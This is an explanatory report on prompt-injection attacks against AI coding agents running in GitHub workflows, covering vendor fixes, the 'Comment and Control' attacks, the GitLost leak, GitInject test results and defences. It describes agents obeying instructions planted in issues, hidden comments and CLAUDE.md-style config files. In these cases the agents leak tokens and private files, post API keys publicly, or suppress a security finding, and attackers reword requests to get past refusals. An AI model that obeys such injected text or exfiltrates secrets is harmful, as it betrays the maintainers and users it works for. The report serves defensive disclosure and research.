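Google first repaired a single workflow, then in April 2026 fixed a more general flaw in Gemini CLI, which GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates 10 out of 10 for severity. Nobody is present to approve the agent's actions in an automated workflow, so a maintainer can run Gemini CLI in `--yolo` mode, which approves all of them. Before the fix, Gemini CLI ignored the detailed list of allowed commands in this mode, so an agent allowed to use only a command that prints text could run any command.

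Pillar Security reported the problem on 16 April and Google released the fix by 24 April, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. Google had tried to keep GitHub tokens away from the agent, but Pillar got the agent to read one that an earlier step had saved on the runner's disk. The update also stopped Gemini CLI from automatically trusting settings files in its working folder. Google warned that both changes could disrupt existing workflows and told users to review theirs.

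Anthropic made a similar fix on 5 May, after Microsoft reported on 29 April that Claude's file-reading tool could access an API key. The fix blocked the tool from opening the system files that exposed the key.

Wiz found that workflows open to all bots also admitted bots an attacker had created. It also showed that an outsider could get Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating software components, to start a workflow on the outsider's behalf. In response, OpenAI added a more precise setting for choosing which bots can start Codex, and stopped trusting Dependabot. Anthropic instead changed its documentation to make clear that the bots a maintainer allows do not need write access, which helps only the maintainers who read it.

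For AI Inference, GitHub replaced the vulnerable summary template in February and retired the underlying service in July.

### "Comment and Control"

Guan's "Comment and Control" attacks, made public in April 2026, worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. When Guan put instructions in a pull request's title, the agent ran commands and published credentials as a security finding. Gemini posted its own API key as a public comment after Guan added a fake section of "trusted" content to an issue.

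Copilot was harder to attack. A maintainer had to assign the issue to it, and GitHub filtered the agent's environment variables, scanned for secrets and restricted network access. Guan hid the instructions in a comment that did not appear on the issue's page and got past all three protections.

Anthropic paid Guan $100, although it rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Google paid $1,337, according to ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's post. GitHub first said it could not reproduce the attack, then paid $500. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub classified the flaw as a known architectural limitation.

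Guan told SecurityWeek that the fixes were too narrow. Google had added protective instructions to Gemini's prompt but left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic had blocked one command instead of allowing only the tools a security review needs. Guan expected a reworded attack on Claude to succeed but had not tried a full attack since the fix.

When *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reported the attacks, none of the three companies had published an advisory or requested a CVE number. Anthropic had updated its documentation to warn that the security reviewer was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks". But Guan knew that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version, and these users had no particular reason to reread the documentation. Security scanners also rely on CVE numbers to find outdated software.

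The Next Web suggests that the companies kept quiet partly because there is no agreed way to disclose flaws that come from a model's behaviour. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the attacks also depended on the tools and credentials around the model, which a vendor can describe and change like any other software. Google did so in its advisory nine days after Guan's post, though for a different flaw.

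### Is the vendor or the workflow's author responsible?

None of the vendors has set out a full position, but GitHub's phrase "known architectural limitation" suggests the view that no vendor can guarantee a model will ignore injected text, so the maintainer has to decide what the agent may read and do. Wiz accepts that leaving permission checks to maintainers is a design choice, but objects that this makes people responsible for a risk they may not understand. It wants the makers of AI actions to build the checks in.

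At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented tests of the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents on the companies' own repositories. The tests showed that a public issue could lead to stolen credentials. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore could not blame users for misconfiguring the agents.

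Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's action, the second and third each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The Gemini flaw appears to be the one Google fixed in April, because Google's advisory credits both Meged and Pillar's researcher. In OpenAI's workflow, Codex ran twice in the same workspace, so instructions planted during the first run could take control of the second, which had more privileges. OpenAI separated the two runs in its own repository. Other projects with a similar design may still be vulnerable, according to Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*.

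In a case from July, the workflow's author bears more of the responsibility. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the security company Noma attacked GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product in which maintainers write an agent's instructions in plain language. Noma set up a workflow that could read every repository in an organisation, including private ones, and post public comments. It then opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales manager, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into a public comment. The model had refused some versions of the request, but Noma found a wording that worked.

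GitHub's guidance for the product already recommended narrow permissions, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as having too many permissions. But Noma asked GitHub to add a specific warning about sharing access between repositories, and The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added one.

Vendors and maintainers share responsibility, but vendors' choices affect far more projects. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, caller checks built into an action protected about six times as many workflows as checks written by maintainers. However, only maintainers know which private repositories or cloud accounts a token can reach.

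### How well models resisted injected text

The most direct evidence on models and defences comes from GitInject, a test framework that Isbarov and colleagues released in June 2026 and later revised. For each run, it creates a new GitHub repository, submits an attack, runs the real workflow and checks the result. Real runs matter because the runner's settings often determine whether an attack succeeds. AgentDojo, a widely used simulated test, wrongly classed 10 of 14 successful attacks as safe.

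Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on workflows that used Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. Some put instructions in the text of an issue or pull request. Others used config-file injection, in which a pull request adds a CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md or AGENTS.md file. The workflow downloads the pull request's version of the project, so the agent loads the attacker's file before starting the review.

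In one test, a pull request added code with a weakness in how it compared security tokens. It also added a CLAUDE.md file saying that another team reviewed such comparisons. Claude found no security problem, but it reported the weakness when the test was run without the file.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out an attack meant only to run up the owner's bill.

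| Model | Issue or pull request text | Config-file injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

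Most of the newer models resisted instructions in issues and pull requests, but seven of the nine followed both config files. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both config files, so maintainers cannot assume that a newer model will ignore a malicious one.

Opus 4.7 was still vulnerable to the billing attack, in which an attacker uses a very long pull request description to ask for a very long answer. One request cost the owner about $1.11, and even when the model refused, the cost was $0.32.

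Isbarov and colleagues ran each case five times, and every GitHub case had the same result every time. They calculate that an attack with no successes in five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43 per cent. An attack that works one time in ten has a 59 per cent chance of failing five times in a row. An attacker who tried that attack 20 times independently would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

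An attack's wording could also affect whether it works. Isbarov and colleagues tried ten paraphrases of two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the results did not change. But Microsoft and Noma both got past a model's refusals by presenting the request differently, which suggests that a determined attacker could do better than the attacks in these fixed tests.

The results may also be out of date, because the vendors have since released newer models and may have changed their products after Isbarov and colleagues reported the flaws.

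### Which defences stopped the attacks

Isbarov and colleagues tested the defences on nine attacks that arrived through pull requests, and on five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work the agent could still do.

| Defence | Attacks still succeeding, out of 9 | Benign tasks completed, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not save the GitHub token on the runner's disk | 6 | 5 |
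| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent runs | 3 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Do not save the token, restrict tools and remove Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
| Do not save the token, restrict tools, remove Markdown files and admit only trusted authors | 0 | 3 |

The easiest improvement is to set `persist-credentials: false` in the checkout step, which downloads the project's files. This stops the step from saving the GitHub token to disk. The setting stopped three attacks without affecting any benign task, and Pillar also recommends it. It does not protect other credentials, such as the Gemini API key.

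Restricting the agent's tools stopped the attacks that used shell commands to steal credentials. It did not stop attacks that only needed the agent to overlook a flaw, because those require no command. Preventing the agent from merging code did not stop it from giving a misleading review in those attacks, but it did give a person a chance to catch the mistake.

Removing Markdown files stopped config-file injection, because CLAUDE.md and similar files are in that format, but it also hides genuine documentation changes from the reviewer. The protection may not last, because Gemini CLI and Claude Code Action can also load instructions or tools from other types of file, which Isbarov and colleagues did not test.

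The trusted-author rule scored best because all nine attacks came from outsiders. The agent still completed four of five tasks under this rule, but the rule would be more limiting for a project that wants an agent mainly to review outsiders' work.

None of the nine attacks used an issue, the usual source of untrusted text in the workflows that Wang and colleagues judged exploitable, so the table is weaker evidence about a triage workflow like the one Daelman attacked. Keeping the token off the disk should still help there, because Pillar's issue-based attack relied on a saved token.

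### How Aikido's advice compares

Daelman recommended restricting the agent's tools, keeping untrusted text out of prompts, treating the model's output as untrusted code, and limiting the damage from a leaked GitHub token by restricting the IP addresses that can use it.

GitInject's results support restricting tools, which stopped four of the nine attacks. But Daelman advised against letting agents write to issues or pull requests, a restriction that Isbarov and colleagues did not test separately. The Gemini CLI flaw also shows that a list of allowed tools is useless if the software ignores it.

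Keeping untrusted text out of the prompt would not stop config-file injection, because the agent loads the file separately. Wang and colleagues advise letting the agent fetch an issue's text itself, but Daelman's test on Claude casts doubt on whether that is safer.

GitInject found that the same instruction could fail in a pull request description but succeed in a config file, so where the text appears can make a difference. Fetching text instead of pasting it may therefore reduce the risk, but GitInject did not compare the two. A maintainer should use fetching only as an extra precaution in a workflow that would be safe even if the model obeyed a stranger's instructions.

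GitInject did not test the advice to treat output as untrusted code, but the survey supports it because most of the exploitable workflows had a Prompt-to-Script path. Checking the model's answer before a script uses it can also take little effort. Restricting IP addresses is probably less useful. It could stop a thief from using a stolen token elsewhere, but it could not stop an injected agent from misusing the token on the runner.

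The four recommendations do not cover the caller check or config files, although Daelman warned elsewhere in the post against disabling the check.

### What safer agents cost

Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, accessing secrets or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally.

A caller check that is on by default keeps strangers from starting the agent, but their issues and pull requests then wait until a maintainer acts. GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each outsider's run. Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the maintainer approves a run, the agent is as exposed as before. The maintainer has to read the submission carefully before approving the run, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to save.

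Narrow permissions limit what a successful attack can reach. The limits have to apply to everything connected to the job, including private repositories, as GitLost showed, and shared caches, as the Cline compromise showed. But an agent confined to one repository cannot answer a question that depends on another, and one without shell access may not be able to run a project's tests.

GitHub's guidance for Agentic Workflows also recommends constraining the agent's outputs by having a separate job make any changes it requests. That job can reject changes outside the agent's task, but checking free text is much harder. In GitLost, the agent was allowed to post comments, and it posted one containing the private file. A stricter triage agent could only choose labels from a fixed list for the issue that triggered it. An attacker could then use the agent's answer to do little more than mislabel that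 issue, but the agent could no longer reply to the person who reported the bug.
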